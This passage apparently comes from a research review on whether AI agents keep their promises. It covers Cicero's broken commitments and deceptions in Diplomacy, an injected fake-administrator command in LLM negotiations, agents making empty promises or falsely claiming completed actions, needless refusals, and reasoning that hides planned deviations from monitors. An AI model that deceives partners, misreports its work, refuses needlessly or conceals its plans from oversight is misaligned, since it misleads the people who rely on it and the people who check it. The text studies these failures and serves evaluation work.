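Cicero then filters its drafts. In the live games, a set of 16 classifiers for nonsense blocked 53% of drafts (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A second filter is meant to catch messages that contradict the plan. It checks whether the imitation model gives Cicero's planned move a lower probability after the message than before. If Cicero plans to move to the North Sea, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then" should pass because it makes that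 move more likely. When the team calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan, but also blocked roughly 240 that were fine.

A third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each draft and discards drafts that would hurt Cicero, such as one telling France which French territory Cicero is about to attack. The team thus deliberately let Cicero keep quiet about an attack, though it tried to stop Cicero from lying about one.

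Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message, and at the deadline it plays its latest plan. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce, and they compare three possible replies:

- If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet and armies.
- If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability, and it attacks first.
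- If England agrees but asks Cicero to vacate two territories as well, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

### How much of Cicero's success came from talking

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know they were playing an AI. The team kept this from them partly because some players in earlier games without messages had tried to identify the AI to attack it.

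These results do not show how much the messages helped, since an agent could also win by choosing better moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two effects. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, these were ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 supply centers, while even the most helpful kind of message gained only 0.2 more than random messages did, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

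Cicero may need messages less when it plays with copies of itself, because it can predict their moves well without any. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games with people, totaling over 200 player-hours. Two to four people played in each game, knowing they would face an AI, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, partly because it held more seats. With 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

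In these games, the researchers recorded the orders each player planned before messaging began. They used a program to extract the moves mentioned in messages, and compared both with the final orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but did not make it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original orders.

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
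| --- | --- | --- |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

The persuasion figures are the more reliable of the two. Cicero persuaded people about half as often as other people did, and it was hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero wins because it knows which moves to make and reacts little to what others write, and these figures fit that view.

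The figures for broken commitments suggest that Cicero kept its word at least as well as people did, but only about half of the cases the program flagged were actually broken commitments. The program also missed broken alliances, because it checked only for specific moves. The percentages are shares of all messages, most of which promise nothing, so they do not show how often promises were broken.

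People were more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, or 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6%, which are shares of all the messages people sent. Those figures make the gap look sixfold because people also sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. Another possible reason is that Cicero was usually winning, which gave people more cause to mislead it.

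People also took a larger share of Cicero's messages for lies, 14.4% compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But only five of the 162 human messages they suspected were actually lies. In a follow-up, *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector that extracts the deal a message proposes and estimates the deal's value to each side, much as Cicero does when it discounts an offer. The detector raised fewer false alarms than an LLM that judged the messages directly.

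Cicero's weak persuasion may be partly due to how little an intent can express. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight kinds of talk in games between people. Discussing specific moves, which intents cover, had the strongest correlation with gaining supply centers (0.24), but building rapport, which intents can't express, was close behind (0.20). These are only correlations, and players who are doing well may have more to talk about.

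### True when sent, false by the deadline

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked with. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, the designers aimed for honesty because strong players rely on it more than casual players do, as alliances allow more complex long-term strategies.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero had a non-aggression agreement with Russia but attacked it anyway. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.

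The developers replied that Cicero changes its plans. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that Cicero's messages match the actions it plans at the time, but "sometimes it changes its mind". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, also wrote that Cicero does not always follow through but does not intentionally lie.

Cicero can easily break its word when it replans. Suppose it has told France that it will move to the North Sea. Germany then writes that it is about to attack France, and Cicero plans again. The English Channel, which France is leaving empty, now looks more valuable. Cicero's earlier message still has some influence, because the planner adds a bonus of 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability the imitation model gives each action, based on the conversation. If the model gives the North Sea 90% and the Channel 5%, the North Sea's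 advantage is 0.003 × ln(0.90 / 0.05), or about 0.009. In this example, Cicero will therefore break its word for any gain of more than about 1% of the game's points. The designers gave the conversation less weight in choosing Cicero's moves than in predicting other players' moves, so that Cicero would not have to copy a typical human move when it found a better one.

France would probably not hear about the change. The model that decided when to write, and to whom, received the board and the conversation as input but not the current plan, so a new plan did not by itself prompt a correction. If Cicero did draft a warning, the third filter might well block it, because it would let France defend itself. An agent working with people on a shared task has no such reason to withhold a change of plan, so its builder could have it compare its final plan with its last message and write again if they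 differ.

Cicero's promises about later turns, such as agreeing to a lasting alliance, were even weaker because its planner chose orders only for the current turn. The later moves in an intent came from a model that imitated what people tend to do.

Cicero also made claims that could not be checked against its intents, which contain only moves. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where Cicero had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The team had tried to prevent such inventions with a list of about 100 blocked words and phrases.

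A change of plan explains the attack on Russia well enough. It explains the North Sea case less naturally, because Cicero would have had to switch from attacking England to defending it and back again within a few messages. That is possible because Cicero planned again after every message. But the language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted its intent, and the filter missed about a third of them, so the promise may never have matched the plan. We can't tell which happened from the messages alone, and the result for England was the same either way. Even if the claim of honesty is correct, it covers only whether a message matches Cicero's plan when the message is sent. Someone deciding whether to rely on Cicero needs to know whether that plan will last.

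### One model for both words and moves

General-purpose LLMs can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary chat models a text description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. The same model sent messages and then, in a separate step, wrote its orders. Even a 24-billion-parameter model with no training on Diplomacy could finish a game, for about a dollar. Larger models generally did better, but the opponents in this test were six copies of a small model, so the scores are not comparable with Cicero's.

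A general model is more flexible than Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that intents gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. A general model can do all of these, and it can move to another game with a new prompt, while Cicero needed thousands of recorded human games to train on.

One drawback is that between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. In Cicero, the planner supplied the moves, so the language model rarely had to work out which were legal.

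A separate planner also helps protect an agent against the other side's messages. Cicero uses incoming messages to predict what players will do, but its planner can still reject a bad proposal. When one LLM does everything, a rival's message is part of the text it uses to decide. Duffy and colleagues had models insert a fake administrator's command into their negotiation messages, telling the receiver to obey. This worked in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The only receiver tested was a small model, Mistral-Small, with no instructions about such tricks, so stronger models may resist better.

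Messages still seem to influence moves in this design. In games without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than another model, Kimi-K2, but its lead nearly disappeared when the models could exchange messages. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. But nothing guarantees such restraint, and the models they tracked often broke their promises.

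*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restores part of the link between plan and message. It uses a conquest game based on Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions and can open one private conversation per turn. An agent that opens a conversation must first write a private plan of one to three sentences, which the model is then given each time it writes a message. Unlike Cicero's intent, this plan is free text and may include misleading the other player. The agent also doesn't have to follow the plan when it later chooses its moves.

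The researchers ran 82 games, each with one person and three AI agents, and then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents only. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People won 41.5% of their games. From the same positions, randomly assigned agents won 22.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. Talking mattered more here than it seems to have for Cicero. In a larger set of AI-only games, an agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when it could not negotiate. O'Neill and colleagues had designed the game to reward negotiation more than tactical skill.

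People kept 65.4% of their agreements, the mixed group of agents 70.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7%. Only Gemini's difference from people was statistically significant. Another LLM read the agents' private reasons and judged that the mixed group had deceived their partner in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini in 31.2%. The researchers had no such record of people's reasons. Gemini could deceive more often than the mixed group and still keep more of its agreements because an agent can hide its real goal while doing exactly what it agreed to do. Someone who checks only whether an agent keeps its agreements will miss this kind of deception.

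When one LLM writes both the plan and the message, the message may contradict the plan from the start. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that when LLM agents did not do what they had announced, their private plan usually already included the deviation. Cicero's developers described a different failure, in which the message matches the plan but the plan then changes.

A small change to the prompt can also make such an agent less honest. When O'Neill and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to use deception when necessary, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the share of agreements kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. The win rate against other AI agents rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, but people might have noticed the deception. Meta had built the link between plan and message into Cicero's training and software, so its developers would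 have had to change the system to get a similar effect. With a general model, anyone who writes the prompt can do this, and the people who receive the messages cannot see the instruction.

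## Checking whether an agent does what it says

People who receive an agent's messages usually can't see its instructions or its plan, but they can often compare what it said with what it did. To reduce the say-do gap, a builder also has to know what causes it, and each cause needs a different test. Suppose an agent writes, "I'll remind you tomorrow," and no reminder arrives:

- The agent may have had no means of sending one. A tester can find this out immediately by comparing the promise with the agent's tools.
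- It may have had a reminder tool but never used it. The log of its tool calls shows this as soon as it has replied.
- It may have lost track of the promise or changed its plan overnight. The tester has to keep watching until the reminder is due.
- It may have dropped the promise because breaking it paid, or because someone pressed it to. The tester has to set up a situation in which keeping the promise costs something.

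### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies empty commitments, which are promises about an action after the agent's current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The turn ends when the agent hands control back to the user. Many chatbots run only when the user writes to them, so without a scheduling tool they can't send a reminder the next day. "I'll email you the summary" is empty if the agent has no email tool, and "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the agent has no way to pass the request on.

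The table applies their rules to replies to "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning."

| Reply | Agent with no tools | Agent with a scheduling tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow," with no tool call | Empty commitment | Possible promise, but the agent took no step to keep it |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow," with a call that sets the reminder | Cannot happen | Promise backed by a step |
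| "Done! Reminder set for 9 am," with no tool call | False claim | False claim |
| "I can't set reminders, but your phone can" | Honest refusal | Needless refusal |

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests of this kind. Users asked the agent to remind them of something, tell them when an event happened, call them back, send a document later, or remember something for next time. The agents worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing cases to a human team. In the main condition, the models were given descriptions of their tools but no information about whether they would run again, which is how companies usually deploy them.

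When they had no tools, four open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and claiming to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. It mostly explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or told the user how to get it done another way.

Each added ability mainly prevented the kind of failure it addressed. The small models failed in 32.8% of responses with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with a human team to call on and 14.8% with a scheduler. With a scheduler, they still promised to send emails and to remember things. They made no tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so these figures may miss some failures, such as a reminder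 set for the wrong day.

The 45.9% does not estimate how often chatbots make empty promises in ordinary use, because every request invited a promise and the researchers wrote more than half of the requests from templates, which produced more failures than requests from real sources did. When Tang and colleagues searched chat logs from 2023 and 2024, in which the assistants had no tools, their software flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People checked 49 of the flagged cases and confirmed only seven. Few users then asked a chatbot to do anything later. The software also raised false alarms in the main experiment, but even if every disputed case counts as a success, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain because the same model did the grading.

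### What it costs to prevent empty promises

An agent that refuses every request for later action never makes an empty promise, but it isn't very useful. Tang and colleagues therefore measured needless refusals as well as failures when they tested three fixes on the small models. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
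| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model to call the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The share of needless refusals counts only requests the agent could have fulfilled, which is about two-thirds of them when it has a scheduler. Out of 1,000 requests to an agent with a scheduler, the strict instruction would therefore prevent about 44 failures and cause about 58 needless refusals. Rewriting would prevent about 125 failures and cause about five needless refusals. Rewriting increased the share of needless refusals more for agents with a memory tool, by 5.0 percentage points.

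Rewriting looks like the best of the three fixes, but it changes only the agent's message. When an agent fails to set a reminder, the user now learns that none is coming, though the reminder still isn't set. None of the fixes made the models reliably call the scheduler. A builder could have the checker prompt the model to make the missing call, which Tang and colleagues did not try.

The small models also differed in ways that a single score would hide. Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its responses without tools, but it used the scheduler far more readily than the others when it had one, and it almost never refused needlessly. Qwen3.5 9B made the fewest bad promises without tools, but it refused 15% of the requests it could have fulfilled with a scheduler. Someone choosing between them should test the exact setup they plan to use.

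### Losing track or changing the plan

An agent that can keep its word may still fail to, and this takes longer to observe. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), agents played Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. The agents kept a diary that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as "Found second city." The researchers checked which plans the agents carried out within ten turns, giving half credit for partial completion. An agent that completes five of its ten plans and partly completes two others scores 60%.

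Scores ranged from 48.2% to 65.8% across three model families. The pooled score rose only from 57.7% after ten turns to 63.4% after twenty, so most of the actions missing at ten turns were still missing at twenty. The sample of 142 plans from 13 games is too small to show which model is most reliable.

The measure also can't show how often the agents forgot. If an enemy army appears, a player who planned to build a university should probably build walls instead, and the measure counts that as a failure. Cicero's developers defended its broken alliances in the same way, saying that the plan had changed. Some lapses are harder to excuse. The agents' guide advised them to check every 20 turns whether a rival was close to winning, which took a single tool call, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of their 20 defeats, they didn't check in the last 20 turns, although doing so would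 have revealed the threat.

The diary entries were notes to the agent itself, so nobody else was relying on them. When someone is relying on a plan, a tester can distinguish forgetting from replanning fairly well by checking whether the agent announced the change in time. An agent that writes on Wednesday, "I can't finish the report by Friday after all," has broken its word but given its colleague two days to adjust. Tang and colleagues also mention two benchmarks for forgetting, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which test whether an agent acts on a delayed intention at the right time.

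Behavior can also drift because the operator replaces the model. Companies often do this while keeping the agent's instructions and memory files, expecting the agent to stay the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three open-weight models and workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields. They asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make, and then argued against its choice.

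In every run, the agent pledged firm commitment to the rules. After the pushback, it broke them in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Running the same model again changed the compliance rate by less than one percentage point, but two of the three possible model swaps changed it by 2.5 and 3.3 points. Every model said it would follow policy, so an operator who only asked the new model would not have noticed these differences. Adding a note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values were the same made no clear difference.

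### Breaking an announcement when it pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games with three to five players. Each model read the rules, the announcement it had supposedly made, and the other players' announcements, then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

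The researchers sorted these deviations by who would gain from them if everyone else kept to their announcements. The last column shows how often the models deviated in each way when the situation allowed it.

| Kind of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
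| Altruistic | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

One of the games shows why a deviation isn't always bad. Three players fish in a lake, and if they catch more than nine fish in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The agent has announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each, so the lake will collapse if everyone keeps their word. If the agent catches only one, the lake survives and the others still get four each. This counts as breaking a promise, but most people would be glad the agent did it.

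The win-win label can also cover choices that hurt everyone if two players make them at once. In another game, everyone loses 5 unless someone volunteers. A volunteer gets 0, and anyone who doesn't volunteer gets 1 if someone else does. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can back out and gain 1 without hurting anyone, as long as the other still volunteers. If both back out for this reason, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5.

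A bigger problem for interpreting the 56.6% is that the models did not make their own announcements. The researchers assigned every possible announcement in turn so that all the models faced the same situations. This makes the comparison fair, but the rate then depends heavily on the list of announcements. In one game, players can contribute zero to five tokens to a shared pool, and a player always earns most by contributing zero. A model that always contributed zero would match its assigned announcement one time in six and "lie" the other 83% of the time. GPT-5's rate in this game was also 83%. The researchers had given the models the goal of maximizing their own payout, with no penalty for deviating and no later rounds.

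The experiment does show that an announcement in the prompt has little effect on most models when they have a reason to ignore it. One exception was Qwen3-30B, which always contributed the number of tokens it had announced and deviated in only 29.4% of scenarios overall. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned announcements would probably break their own too. That is plausible, but agents that write their own messages may deviate less often, because they announce what they already plan to do, or more often, because they announce cooperation to influence the others. *When Agents Lie* found that agents had usually planned their deviations in advance, which suggests that at least some of them announce cooperation for this purpose.

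### Whether an apology predicts better behavior

An agent that has let someone down may apologize and say it will do better, and people can check whether it does that too. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this by having pairs of agents, both copies of the same model, play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told the agents how the previous round had gone. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote a short message if it did, and picked a reason from a list. The two agents then saw each other's answers and chose whether to cooperate.

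After an agent had defected against a cooperating partner and apologized, how often it then cooperated varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologized, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time when it had apologized and 41% when it hadn't. Mistral Large 3 cooperated 48% of the time after apologizing. When both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated less often after an apology (49%) than without one (94%).

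An agent's stated reason didn't help much in predicting whether cooperation would follow. When agents that had defected against a cooperator chose "repair trust" as their reason, the next round ended in mutual cooperation about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral. In a second experiment, agents could back up an apology by taking over part of the penalty their partner had suffered, but this didn't always make the apology reliable. Mistral did this in all 30 cases in which it had exploited its partner, then cooperated in 18 of them. Claude did so in 14 of its 30 cases, then cooperated in five of those. GPT-5.5 did so 29 times and Gemini eight times, and both cooperated afterwards every time.

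The agents chose whether to apologize and pay, so these are only associations, and Ufeoshi and colleagues can't say whether apologizing made any agent more cooperative.

Some messages also described the options wrongly. In the game, Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation, but Mistral and Claude sometimes urged their partner to join them in choosing Option A and called this cooperation. In one condition, Mistral did this in all 30 cases and chose Option A every time, while its partner chose Option B in 21 of them. A partner who trusted the word "cooperation" would have been badly misled, but a tester who checks only whether the agent chose the option it proposed would miss the problem. The experiment can't show whether the agents were trying to persuade their partner, had misread the penalties, or wrote their messages and chose their actions inconsistently.

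### What visible reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester who can read it may find a plan to break a promise before the model carries it out. Such a plan is good evidence, but it often doesn't appear in the reasoning. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the models' explanations in 20,428 cases where the models deviated from their announcements. In about half of the cases, the model never mentioned the announcement in its explanation. It acknowledged the change in some way in 46%, and it treated the change as breaking a promise or reasoned about it strategically in only 16%. The share with no mention ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

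Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these deviations came from unreflective pursuit of the payoff rather than deliberate deception. The models may well have ignored the announcement. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning users can see, so a model could have considered the announcement without the text showing it.

Suppose an agent breaks 10% of its promises, and a tester who reads its reasoning can detect 46% of those breaks in advance, with no false alarms. If the tester finds nothing wrong, the chance that the agent will break the promise falls from 10% to (0.1 × 0.54) / (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9), or 5.7%. If the tester could detect 90% of breaks, the chance would fall to 1.1%. The value of reading the reasoning therefore depends on how often it omits signs that the agent will break a promise, which the tester usually doesn't know.

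An agent's reasoning can also support a different action from the one recorded. In one published case, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch no fish. It argued in its explanation for keeping that commitment, but the recorded action was to catch five. The researchers recorded the most common choice from five attempts, so the explanation may come from an attempt in which the model kept its word. Anyone who uses reasoning as evidence has to make sure it comes from the same attempt as the action.

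Writing out more reasoning doesn't necessarily make behavior more consistent. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which values, such as security or tradition, they would encourage in a given situation. They compared the answers with the advice the models gave, with and without a written reasoning step. With reasoning, the match got worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing gets about 0.30, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Checking and rewriting the final reply improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. These results are only indirect evidence about promises, because values are much vaguer than intentions and giving advice is not the same as acting.

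Visible reasoning may also become less useful over time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

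### Why the rates can't be compared

Sometimes an agent says it won't do something and does it anyway. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models ordinary office tools and harmful workplace requests, such as filtering women out of a list of job applicants. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it made a harmful call while refusing or objecting in words. When the researchers replayed these harmful calls in a simulated company, 69% of them changed the company's records. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

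The 8.57% figure is the share of contradictions among the 16,822 trials in which the models made substantive tool calls. The same roughly 1,440 contradictions are only 0.7% of all 194,368 completed trials. Someone who has just read a refusal would need a different figure, the share of refusals that come with a harmful call. The count is also uncertain, because a person who checked 83 of the Portuguese cases agreed with only two-thirds of the contradictions that the grading model had flagged.

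The other studies differ at least as much in what they count.

| Study | What the agent "said" | Counted out of | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | A promise, or a claim to have acted | All replies to follow-up requests, with no tools | 45.9% for small models, 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Shi and colleagues | An announcement the researchers assigned | All game scenarios | 56.6% |
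| Andrews and colleagues | A plan in its own diary | All plans checked | 34% to 52% |
| Kang and colleagues | A general pledge to follow the rules | Decisions after pushback | 2.9% to 6.2% |
| Bonás and colleagues | A refusal or objection | Cases with a substantive tool call | 8.57% |

This table is not good evidence that agents keep general pledges much better than specific announcements, because the studies differ in other ways. The models in the fishing game were told to maximize their payout, while those in the compliance test were told to follow the rules, and the models vary widely in size and age. A person deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how often that agent, with its current tools and instructions, keeps the kind of promise it has just made. That rate can't be determined for a particular deployment from these studies, but the deployer can measure it.

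### A test a deployer can run

1. List what the agent can do after it replies: whether it runs again, what it remembers, whom it can contact and what work it can pass on. Collect real requests that invite a promise, including some that the agent can't fulfill.
2. Take every statement about a future or completed action from the replies, and write it down as an action and a deadline before looking at what happened. Count statements that are too vague for this separately, because nobody can hold the agent to them.
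3. Compare each statement with the list of abilities and the log of tool calls. Record empty promises, promises without the necessary call, calls with the wrong details and false claims of completion. Record needless refusals as well, or the most timid agent will look best.
4. Give the agent other work and wait until the promises fall due. Mark each one as kept, withdrawn in time or silently broken, using outside records and not the agent's own report.
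5. Repeat the test with a reason to break the promise, such as a better offer or a manager who asks for an exception. Let the agent make the promise in its own words first, and run the same task without the pressure for comparison.
6. Divide the number of broken promises by the number of promises, not by the number of messages, and report each cause separately. If the agent keeps all of 100 independent test promises, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 promises without a failure.
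7. Run the test again whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change.

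## Talking with people in a shared task

Even if an agent keeps its word, cooperation depends on people acting on what it says. Its designer can decide whether and when it talks during a shared task, and whether it tells people that it is a machine. Most experiments on these choices use the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a person can gain by not cooperating with their partner and researchers can count how often people do so.

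### An algorithm with a list of phrases

Machines could use language to win cooperation before they could hold a conversation. In 2018, researchers published S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm for games that two players repeat many times. S# chooses among a set of simple strategies and tends to keep using one while its payoffs meet a target that the algorithm adjusts during play. Before each round, it describes its current strategy with phrases from a fixed list, such as "Let's cooperate." It also uses its partner's phrases to help choose its next strategy.

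In the last of three studies, people played three different games without knowing whether their partner was S# or another person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many of the people broke some of their commitments, but S# typically carried out the plans it proposed because its phrases came from the strategy it was about to follow. Meta later built this link between plan and message into Cicero. At least in a game about sharing blocks, an early version of S# earned substantially more with people when it sent them messages, even though it ignored theirs.

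The result is now mostly of historical interest, since an LLM can answer questions and discuss any plan. It also doesn't show how people would have responded if they had known S# was a machine.

### One conversation before the game

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a similar test with a recent LLM. Their 234 participants, recruited at two British universities, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either GPT-5.2 or another participant, and they knew which. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each participant played seven games, and the AI began each one with no memory of the last.

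In a single round, defecting always pays more. Repetition changes this. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy called Grim Trigger. Defecting now gains you 37 − 30 = 7 points. It also loses you 30 − 17 = 13 points in every later round. If the chance of another round is δ, you can expect δ / (1 − δ) later rounds, so cooperating is at least as good when

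13 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35

At 80%, you can expect four more rounds, so defecting gains 7 points and loses 52.

Mutual defection is also stable, because nobody gains by cooperating alone, so your best choice depends on your partner. Following Grim Trigger earns you 45 points more than always defecting if your partner also follows it, but 17 fewer if your partner always defects. Starting with cooperation therefore has the higher expected score if you think the chance of a Grim Trigger partner is above 17 / (17 + 45), or about 27%. In this respect the repeated game resembles the Stag Hunt, and talk can help by changing what each side expects, even though it binds no one. Aumann's objection still applies, because a partner who plans to defect gains 20 points in the first round if you cooperate, and so would also like you to believe a promise of cooperation.

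| Partner and chat | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One chat raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and the effect appeared in the first round. Without chat, only 50% to 65% of people cooperated in that round, depending on the game. GPT-5.2 did so in about 90% or more of its games in every condition, so the chat changed people's behavior much more than the model's. As people gained experience without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Chat still raised cooperation by almost 30 points in those last games.

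Both groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while the silent group and the pairs of people were in Birmingham, so location may explain some of the differences in cooperation. The student populations are similar enough that location is unlikely to account for the whole 35-point difference between chat and silence. It could easily account for the 8 or 9 points between AI and human partners, though, and people also had up to 120 seconds per round to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds with each other. This smaller difference was at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games. The experiment gives good reason to think that people who can talk to GPT-5.2 cooperate with it about as much as with a person, but it doesn't show that they prefer the AI.

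### When to talk again

Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one percentage point compared with chatting once. Anwar and Georgalos contrast this with Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between people, which used the same payoffs and chance of continuing, and in which talking every round raised cooperation from 79% to 90%. They suggest that there was little cooperation to repair with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected first.

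The earlier experiment also randomly registered 10% of actions as their opposite, so a cooperator could look like a defector and have a reason to explain what happened. Players in the newer experiment always saw what the other side had actually done, so that experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which deliveries get lost or two people read the same record differently. An agent in such a task should probably be able to talk again when something goes wrong.

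Repeated chat seemed to help after a defection. Without chat, the AI almost always punished a defection by defecting itself, for an average of 2.4 rounds and often until the game ended. When the players could talk every round, punishment lasted an average of 0.85 rounds. But cooperation broke down in 32% of games with repeated chat, about as often as with a single chat (27%).

### Who kept promises and who bluffed

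Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people followed by finding the mix of six simple rules that best fit their choices. About 40% of people fit "always defect" without chat, but almost nobody did with chat. When people could talk every round, the most common strategy with another person was Tit-for-Tat (40%), which copies the partner's last move. With the AI, Tit-for-Tat disappeared and the most common strategy was "always cooperate" (40%, compared with 15% with a person).

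We don't know what most of these people would have done if GPT-5.2 had defected, so we can't conclude that they trusted it enough to cooperate unconditionally. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays Tit-for-Tat behave identically until a partner defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI came after any defection in the same game. The difference in "always cooperate" was also not quite statistically significant.

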